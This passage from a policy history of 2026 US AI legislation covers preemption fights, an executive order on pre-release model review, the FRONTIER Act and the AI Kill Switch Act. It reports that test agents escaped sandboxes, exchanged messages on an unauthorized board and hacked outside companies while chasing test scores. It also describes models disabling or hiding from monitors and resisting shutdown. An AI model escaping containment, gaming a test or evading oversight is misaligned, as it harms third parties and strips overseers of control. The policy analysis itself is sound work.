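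Together these proposals would leave a gap in the oversight of unreleased models. Suppose a company discovers that an unreleased model keeps disabling the software that monitors it. The Food and Drug Administration could act if the model were part of a medical device, and the Federal Aviation Administration could act if it were flying a plane. Neither would have authority over a model still inside the company, and a state could not require precautions during its development. Kraus expects that the most likely target in California's SB 53 would be the duty to publish and follow a safety framework, while the duty to report serious incidents might survive.

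States would also lose the power to penalize developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. This would protect companies that had ignored an obvious danger as well as those that could not have prevented the crime.

The framework left more room for laws protecting children, an issue that had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* suggests that the White House may have recognized the issue's popularity in both parties. But the framework would spare only "generally applicable" child protection laws. Kraus points out that this could leave laws written for AI chatbots open to preemption, although the December order had ruled out proposing to preempt lawful state protections for children.

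House Speaker Mike Johnson and Ted Cruz supported the framework, and Maria Cantwell said that it "identifies key areas to address". The White House said in its announcement, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), that it hoped to turn the framework into law within months. The White House tried to pair preemption with online safety bills for children, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, but the House and Senate were far apart on the details of those bills.

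### Congress sees Mythos

In early April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to release to the public. The company claimed the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to the Bloomberg Government editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026). Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic worked with a group of large companies to fix such flaws before attackers could use them.

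Dean Ball, who had helped write the Action Plan, told The Hill that people in the administration were realizing AI had not plateaued, though some officials had predicted the previous summer that it would. "The administration was not prepared to deal with this," he said. Ball had since disagreed with the White House and was not a neutral witness, but his account suggests that the reaction to GPT-5 had left some officials less ready for the next advance.

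On April 16 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), on Rep. Dave Min's website, reports that many members worried about Mythos. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill everyone, but wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's top Democrat, had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits. Other members asked about pornographic deepfakes, federal workers' use of chatbots, and whether an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let soldiers use lethal force.

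The next week, Anthropic and OpenAI gave separate classified briefings to House Homeland Security Committee staff, according to Anews' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). Members had also recently watched a demonstration of how "jailbroken" models, whose safeguards had been removed, could help someone plan a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary". Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, was alarmed that most of it was "readily off the shelf" and said that Congress was "light years behind", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

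Members of the same committee saw Mythos for themselves on May 13. An attendee told CyberScoop that both parties focused on keeping America's lead in AI, mostly in computing power. They also asked whether federal agencies were using Mythos. Chairman Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, later described a closed-door demonstration in which Mythos, on Anthropic's instructions, broke into a banking system through a weakness it had discovered and took money from accounts. It then repaired the weakness, according to The News International's *It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026).

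Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, made the most alarming claim. He told a Senate hearing on June 11 that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). An official gave the Associated Press a narrower account, reported in Finley (2026), *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. In a joint test with intelligence agencies, Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but this did not mean that it could exploit them in that time. Even the narrower account was a good reason to fix the vulnerabilities quickly.

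Apart from Crane's question, most of this concern was about misuse. Mythos therefore showed members one danger clearly without settling whether AGI was near or whether people could control AGI. It also made them want the government to have the model, but a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was an obstacle.

In March the Pentagon formally labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company sued. Anthropic said the Pentagon was punishing it for refusing to remove safeguards against autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. According to Thomas (2026), in *Anthropic's Clark Briefs Lawmakers Amid Suit*, the administration said the dispute was about procurement and national security. The dispute led to bills in Congress. In June Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Jack Reed prepared a bill that would require human oversight of military AI and a manual override until systems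 proved reliable. Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand, Democrats from Michigan and New York, had already introduced similar bills.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns defense against hackers. It gave national security, Pentagon and civilian agencies 30 days to take steps to strengthen their cyber defenses. It directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to patch first. The Department of Homeland Security would help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including advanced models where appropriate. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

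The more novel part deals with models before their release. Officials had 60 days to create a classified test of hacking ability and choose the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would decide which models crossed it. Unlike the compute thresholds in most bills, this one is based on what a model can do, so it would cover a small model that hacks unusually well. But it would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology, or one that resisted its operators' control but was not especially good at hacking.

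Developers could then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they gave it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers and the government would choose those partners together. The order's wording can give the government access more than 30 days before public release, although Finley and others reported that the 30 days came before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a few banks on September 1 and to the public on October 1, the government could have it from August 2, two months before the public.

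All of this is voluntary. The order states that the section on frontier models does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot read a licensing power into the section, but Congress could still pass a licensing law, and the administration keeps any powers it has under other laws.

Finley reports that ten days after the order, the administration required Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) apparently refers to the same episode when it describes the administration requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model. Developers would have had good reason to consider this when deciding whether to volunteer.

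The Congressional Research Service identified several weaknesses in the voluntary scheme. Developers could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, and the review could be too short to find the dangers. Agencies would also collect sensitive details of many models in one place, which would attract spies. The order provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

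Law firms and analysts disagreed about how much had changed. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) called the order a notable evolution in the administration's position, while the Congressional Research Service thought it broadly continued the government's reliance on voluntary tests and partnerships. Each is partly right. Trump, who had revoked Biden's reporting requirements on his first day in office, was now asking to see models early, but companies could refuse.

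The Research Service also noticed a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to security against attackers. Mark Beall had asked in 2025 for classified tests of weaponization and loss of control. The order created a classified test only for hacking. A separate memorandum that Trump signed on June 5 required AI used in national security to be "steerable, and controllable", but it applied only to systems the government adopted.

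Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a letter that same week asking Congress to make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. It also describes a familiar pattern in which an AI company produces a frighteningly powerful model, officials rush to respond, and states advance laws that prompt Congress to seek a federal standard. Two days after Trump signed the order, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of such a standard.

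### Sacks and Krishnan leave their posts

By the time Trump signed the order, Sacks was no longer his AI and crypto czar. His 130 nonconsecutive days as a special government employee had run out in March, according to Mitchell (2026) in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. He became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the president's council of science and technology advisers. Some reports in June still called him the AI czar.

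Sacks still had influence. He persuaded Trump to delay signing the order, warning that a voluntary review could become compulsory in practice if companies felt they needed the government's approval, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House*. Elon Musk also spoke to Trump about the order by phone. Weeks later, Trump signed a compromise that gave the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90.

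It is unclear when officials made the cut from 90 days. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the final text was nearly identical to a draft that leaked on May 22. Officials either made the cut before the leak or included it among the few later changes.

Sacks's warning was reasonable. A company that wants federal contracts may find it hard to refuse a request from the NSA, and the directive to Anthropic showed that the administration was also willing to use compulsion. But shortening the review does little to relieve that pressure and mainly gives the testers less time.

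Krishnan announced on June 6 that he would leave at the end of the month. He planned to build institutions to work on issues such as energy, data centers and "a clear path for Americans to experience the benefits of AI", according to Financial Express' *Trump's Indian-origin AI advisor steps down* (2026). Sacks said Krishnan would continue as an outside adviser. The Spokesman-Review points out that former officials who advise from outside do not face the same conflict-of-interest rules as those in office.

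Officials' growing worry about new models seems to explain the change in policy better than the two men's departures do. The Spokesman-Review reports that Mythos and similar models had increasingly worried Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Some officials then reconsidered the approach that Sacks and Krishnan had promoted. Krishnan was still in the White House in May, when he was on the team that persuaded Google, Microsoft and xAI to give the government early access to their models, according to Bloomberg's *Trump AI policy adviser Krishnan is giving up White House role*. The two advisers did not prevent the government from asking to see new models, but the request remained voluntary, as they would have wanted.

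The Spokesman-Review did not mention a successor to Krishnan. Kratsios remained the president's science adviser, but other agencies now had most of the responsibility for frontier models. In December Trump had required several officials to consult Sacks about state AI laws. The June order gave Sacks's old post no role and put the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge of the new reviews.

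## June–November 2026: the FRONTIER Act and the fight over state laws

On June 4, 2026, two days after Trump invited AI developers to show the government their most capable models, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed requiring outside inspection. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would also have barred states from regulating how companies build AI models. On July 23 they replaced its safety provisions with a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and on November 19 Trahan published an outline for rewriting that bill. Each new version would have overridden fewer state laws than the one before.

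### The state laws at stake

By June, the legislatures of three large states had passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who warn of dangers. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements but allows 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, which IAPP's *A View from DC* identifies as the main difference from the other two laws.

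A company could comply with much of this using one set of documents, since a framework written for California would probably need few changes for New York. Three laws are also far fewer than the 50 regimes that supporters of preemption warn about, though other states could easily copy them.

### The draft of June 4

The draft's heaviest duties would have applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each would have had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework would have had to cover the company's internal use of its models, including the danger that a model would get around its overseers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Every six months, independent auditors with full access to the company's records, staff and systems would have checked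 whether it followed its framework. Violations would have carried penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that CAISI would have licensed the auditors and received reports of critical safety incidents. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) gives the reporting deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California has the same deadlines.

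In exchange, states would have been barred for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). They could still have regulated models once they were deployed and enforced laws that apply to everyone. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and would "federalize" the three states' frontier safety laws. The auditing and transparency duties would also have expired after three years, so Congress would have had to renew both the duties and the limits on states to keep them in force.

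State lawmakers objected at once. On June 16, 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent wrote to Congress demanding that it remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Michael Moore, a state senator from Trahan's home state of Massachusetts, joined a warning that the plan could severely weaken the state's consumer protections, including its data privacy laws. The warning went too far, because the draft preserved general privacy and consumer laws. But some privacy rules restrict how companies build models. If a state had banned training AI on residents' medical records without their consent, a company could have argued that the ban regulated development, and the state might have been unable to enforce it until the three-year preemption ended.

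Ted Lieu, who had led the 2024 task force with Obernolte, and the other co-chairs of House Democrats' AI commission wrote that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter". The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, also opposed it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) told MeriTalk, in *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, that tying state lawmakers' hands would be "a generational mistake".

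Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. White House support was less certain because the administration had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* noted that many observers thought the draft would not get out of committee.

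### What changed in July

The sponsors split the package into separate bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the Science Committee in July (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The sponsors put the rules for frontier developers in H.R. 9925, which they had reworked over seven weeks of feedback.

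| | Draft of June 4 | H.R. 9925, July 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for bigger companies |
| Risk framework | Large developers publish one | Large developers publish one that meets federal minimum requirements |
| Audits | Every six months, by a licensed auditor | Yearly for large developers; the very largest also need a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months |
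| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; also to law enforcement within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Emergency powers | None in Broadband Breakfast's summary | Commerce secretary can suspend work on a model or its use |
| Preemption | State laws on developing AI models, for three years | State duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no expiry date |

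The July bill, as printed by Congress, sorts developers by revenue and spending on AI development over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, argued that this would let smaller companies build new technology instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape".

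The new test also covers some companies that the old one missed. A hypothetical lab that earned $60 million over three years while spending $2 billion would count as large, even though its annual revenue was far below $500 million. If the same lab had no revenue and relied entirely on investors' money, it would not count as large however much it spent. It could then work on superintelligence for years without publishing a safety framework, though it would still have to report incidents.

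Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, so only Congress could extend the bill to dangerous models trained with less compute.

### Who decides that a model is safe enough

The yearly audit would check whether a large developer was following its own framework. A company could pass by following a weak framework, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements. The bill therefore adds a second examination for very large developers, to assess whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license "independent verification organizations" to carry it out.

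Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation considers this the bill's great strength, because verifiers could change their methods as models improved and Congress would not have to write technical standards that soon went out of date. The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each, but for some dangers nobody can calculate this reliably.

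Suppose a model will produce $20 billion in benefits but might help someone release a virus that kills a million people. Count each death as a loss of $10 million:

- If the chance of the attack is 1%, the expected loss is $100 billion, and the model fails.
- If the chance is 0.1%, the expected loss is $10 billion, and the model passes.

Two competent verifiers could easily disagree by a factor of ten about how likely such an event is. Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, so the more optimistic one might get more business. The bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules. The under secretary could also order extra assessments, and would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved did not meet the standard. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because victims could sue a licensed verifier only over death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct.

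In 2024 Obernolte had called licensing AI developers "the wrong path". His bill would instead license the verifiers who assess developers' models. Within 14 days of a verifier's report, a developer would have to explain how it was responding to any recommendations. It wouldn't have to adopt them and could release a model that the verifier had criticized, though the under secretary could write rules requiring corrections in some cases.

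The bill deals more directly with unreleased models than Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill did. Large developers would normally have to report every three months on the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, including using an AI system to design its successor. All frontier developers would also have to report a model that deceived them to escape monitoring, if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

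Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor, argued for these reports by saying that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and that such incidents shouldn't "stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In June she had argued for the draft mainly as a way to avoid falling behind China.

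The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for three years. H.R. 9925 authorizes no money for the new under secretary, apart from fees to cover the cost of registering developers. An official with few staff would struggle to license verifiers, write several sets of rules within 180 days and read every incident report.

### The power to stop a model

Section 8 of H.R. 9925 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". If the secretary served a provisional order on September 1, the process would go as follows:

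- The developer could request a hearing by September 11. The secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request and would bear the burden of justifying the order.
- The provisional order would lapse by October 16 unless the secretary replaced it with a final one.
- A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it by making a new finding of danger.

Courts could not review the order until it became final, except on constitutional claims. A company might therefore lose the use of its best model for about six weeks before a judge examined the evidence. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

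The argument for this power is that a dangerous model could cause harm before a court could review the case. But the bill defines "imminent" broadly, to cover any "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a risk can be present even if the disaster is years away. A secretary could therefore use the power to stop a project early out of caution, or to act against a company that had quarreled with the administration, as Anthropic had that spring.

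The same section would also make this procedure the only legal way for the government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order like the one in June that cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models would then require written reasons from the commerce secretary and a right to a hearing, unless the administration could justify the order on other grounds.

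### Which state laws would fall in July

H.R. 9925 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the bill's targets. California's rule on training-data summaries would probably survive, since its purpose has little to do with catastrophe. SB 53's protections for employees would probably survive too. Public Knowledge endorsed the bill after the sponsors narrowed the preemption, according to a Trahan release on Capitol Releases.

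Because the bill uses the word "new", California might argue that duties it imposed before the bill passed remain in force. The sponsors' summary shows that they intended the opposite, but the summary is not part of the law.

ARI welcomed some of the changes but still had serious objections. It warned that the preemption might extend beyond catastrophic risks to the ordinary safety of patients and consumers. The incident-reporting clause could have this effect because, although its heading refers to frontier AI, its text covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" of any size. If a state required makers of diagnostic software to report errors that injured patients, a small company could argue that the federal bill overrode the state's rule, even though its model was far too small to fall under the bill's own reporting duty. Adding the word "frontier" to the text would fix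 much of the problem.

ARI also disliked that the July text's block on state laws had no expiry date. The June draft would have blocked more state laws, but the block would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. Under the July text, it would end only if Congress passed another law.

States would get some enforcement power in return. Their attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers for violations. But if the US attorney general sued first over the same violation, the states would have to wait until that case ended, even if federal lawyers pursued it slowly or halfheartedly.

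Not all House Democrats opposed the sponsors. Sam Liccardo, whose California district includes much of Silicon Valley, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits. "We need to get Jay's legislation done," he said. H.R. 9925 was then still waiting for an Energy and Commerce hearing. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a bill that recombined the pieces.

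### Preemption without Congress

Meanwhile, the administration was trying to weaken state laws under Trump's December 2025 order. Its clearest success came in Colorado. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI each sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, a law on algorithmic discrimination that Trump's order had criticized. On May 14, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notifying people. Broadband Breakfast reports that EPIC, a privacy group, thought the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

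The lawsuits probably added to the pressure on Colorado to change its law, but Polis had signed the original with reservations, and legislators had already postponed it in 2025. Because the state changed the law before a judge could rule, the administration won no precedent to use against California or New York.

The Federal Trade Commission missed Trump's March deadline for a policy statement. On July 1, it voted only to seek comments on a proposed statement. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Colorado had replaced that law seven weeks before the vote. EPIC told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state law.

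EPIC's objection is strong because Congress had not created a federal regulatory scheme for AI. The commission's theory about deception would also be hard to use against Illinois's audits, since a company can undergo an audit without deceiving anyone.

Other states went ahead with AI laws. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad one that spring, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 despite the threat of a federal lawsuit. In late November it was still unclear whether a court would rule on the administration's legal theories before Congress passed its own law.

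### Trahan's floor, and what it would do in Illinois

Trahan's outline of November 19 would replace the July bill's ban with floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. The full text was not yet out on November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which described no change other than preemption. Any changes to coverage, risk frameworks, audits, incident reports or the secretary's emergency powers would be clear only from the bill's text.

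A hypothetical developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years would be "large" but not "very large" under the July bill. If Illinois's law also covered the company and the July text had become law on March 1, 2027, Illinois could never have enforced its audit requirement against the company. The company would instead have had to hire an auditor under the federal rules by March 1, 2028. Illinois's audits start in 2028 anyway, so the switch would have caused little delay.

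The gap would have been longer for the other duties. California and New York would have lost their requirements for safety frameworks on the day the bill passed, but developers would have had a year to publish the federal ones. The under secretary would have had 180 days just to set up a way to report incidents. The wait for a verifier could have been longer still for very large developers, because that duty would have begun a year after the first suitable license. ARI's warning that preemption would start immediately while the market for verifiers took years to build was reasonable, though less true of ordinary audits.

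If the November floor replaced the July ban and nothing else changed, an Illinois rule that had auditors check only whether the company followed its own framework would duplicate the federal rule and might be preempted. If the auditors also had to judge whether the framework was adequate, the rule would probably survive for this company, because the July bill requires that judgment only for very large developers. For a company ten times the size, which already had a federal verifier reporting twice a year, the same rule might add nothing to the federal requirements. A court would have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole or separately for each company.

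The floor would matter more for future laws. If a serious accident in 2029 convinced Illinois that audits should be quarterly, the state could require that under the November outline, but it would have to persuade Congress first under the July text.

### Why Obernolte held back

Obernolte had not signed on to the rewrite by the end of November. Broadband Breakfast does not give his reason, and he may have been waiting for the full text. But a floor would let states set different, stricter rules, so accepting it would mean giving up much of what he had promised his party. In July his office had described the bill as a uniform national standard to "prevent a patchwork of state regulations", and he had told developers that they would get "clear rules of the road".

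Trahan had also promised "a single, clear national standard" in July, but her switch to a federal floor, which states could exceed, is easier to explain. Axios had predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, their leaders would probably prefer the party's own AI framework to her deal with Obernolte. After they won it in November, a floor gave her a better chance of keeping Democratic support for her bill.

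Technology companies had even more reason to dislike the change. CCIA, whose members include large technology companies, had not been among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill. CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Based on its own assumptions, it expects about $561 billion of that to come from extra tax revenue due to faster AI adoption.

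Even if the estimate is right, it is a poor guide to the economic value of H.R. 9925. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and the July bill would have left most such laws in place. An employer deciding whether to buy AI software is also unlikely to care how quickly the developer must report a loss of control. Companies that train frontier models would benefit somewhat from a single set of audits and reports, but CCIA's estimate doesn't measure that benefit separately.

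## July–October 2026: AI agent break-ins, a bill to ban superintelligence and a voluntary accord

In July 2026, while Obernolte and Trahan were finishing the FRONTIER Act, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Over the next three months, members of Congress called for federal tests, the power to shut models down, and a ban on superintelligence. The heads of leading AI companies asked for rules, and Trump offered a voluntary agreement. By early October, Congress had not passed any of the bills.

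### How a test became an attack

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that should have had no internet access. Between July 11 and 13, agents escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged the agents had also accessed four other publicly available services.

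Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, described one model deciding that the fastest way to pass the test was to find the answer key online. But according to METR's investigation, published in late August, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

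In both accounts the agents were pursuing a good result on a test, much like the boat in Jack Clark's story that went in circles collecting points. Neither account suggests that they had turned against people or wanted power. But unlike the boat, which harmed nobody outside its video game, these agents attacked a real company. OpenAI also took a week to identify its own agents, which is worrying because a company can't stop an attack by its agents until it knows they are responsible.

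Other companies then disclosed their own incidents. At the end of July, Anthropic said that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments run by outside evaluators and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. The earliest case was in April. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave the model internet access.

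Anthropic also blamed badly configured tests, and better-run test facilities would probably have prevented those incidents. Human error therefore explains how the models got online, but not why a model with an internet connection attacked a real organization. Developers have to fix both problems, because nobody can keep every model offline forever.

### An inquiry, a briefing and a letter

Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in early September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, whose warnings Don Beyer had cited, briefed lawmakers privately. Ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up the pending AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

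On September 3, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a modest bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct NIST to publish voluntary guidelines on how organizations can safely deploy AI agents. The bill would do little about incidents like July's, which happened during developers' own tests, before anyone had deployed the agents.

Hawley and Blumenthal wanted a vote on S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they had introduced a year earlier to create a testing program at the Energy Department. In a letter to congressional leaders, they wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the damage agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported the letter on September 15.

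Five days earlier, Semafor had reported on what was almost certainly a different bipartisan Senate bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, wrote that senators from both parties might introduce the bill as early as the following week, but S. 2938 had been before the Senate since September 29, 2025, the date on the U.S. Congress text of the bill. Semafor illustrated the article with a photograph of Amy Klobuchar, which hints at her involvement but doesn't prove it.

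The break-in strengthened the case for S. 2938 but also exposed problems with it. OpenAI's agents escaped during the kind of test that the Energy Department would have to run. Federal testers would need stronger barriers than OpenAI had, and they would be testing models from every large developer. The bill's main sanction, a ban on deployment, also would not have stopped a company from carelessly testing an unreleased model on its own premises.

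Solender points out that Congress now tends to cooperate across party lines mainly in a crisis. His examples are the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety that passed in the two years after the Covid pandemic began to ease and a mob attacked the Capitol. The comparison makes the AI bills look somewhat more likely to pass than they were, because Joe Biden wanted and signed those laws, whereas Trump opposed new rules for AI.

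House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before it left for a six-week recess lasting until after Election Day. He told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". The incidents had opened what John Kingdon called a policy window, and members had bills ready, unlike in 2025. But the majority's leaders decide what reaches the House floor, and they could wait for the alarm to fade without having to persuade anyone that the danger was imaginary.

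### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their bill on July 23, three days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. The draft on Lieu's website (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) is time-stamped July 13, before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so they had not written it in response to the attack.

The bill would cover AI systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Then $100 million buys 50 million hours, or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, a little less than the FRONTIER Act's threshold. If rental prices halved, the same money would buy twice as many operations, and the bill would no longer cover some models. The secretary of homeland security would have to revisit the definitions every year and could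 correct for this.

A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from producing answers, cut off users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the model down. It would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version, because a hospital or power company might depend on the model.

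After a "covered incident", the secretary could order the company to take any proportionate action, up to a shutdown. Four kinds of event would count:

- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least ten people or causing at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a model hides an ability, intention or action from a system that monitors it or can shut it down;
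- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would be denied. The company could also take the case to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Violating an order could cost up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

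Lieu used the Hugging Face break-in to argue for the bill, but it is doubtful that the bill would have applied. All four kinds of incident count only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured test. The government could reply that the test ended when they left the controlled environment, which is a sensible reading, but a company with good lawyers would dispute it. The bill also covers a company only if it offers the AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, so an unreleased model would not qualify. The secretary could close this second gap by changing the definition of a covered company, but Congress would have to clarify the testing exception.

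The sponsors announced that the secretary could act against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu), but the draft requires an incident to have happened first. The secretary could still act before anyone was hurt, because a model that merely hides something from its monitors has caused an incident. The fourth category, the pursuit of an unintended goal, is the most open to abuse because almost any malfunction can look like it, and a secretary who disliked a company could search for a malfunction to justify acting against it.

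A switch also works only on computers that the company controls, so it would not stop a model that people had already downloaded or one that had copied itself elsewhere. If Congress passed both this bill and the July version of Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, the two could conflict, because the FRONTIER Act would make the commerce secretary's procedure the only way to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security would surely argue that the department had no authority to issue it.

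### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

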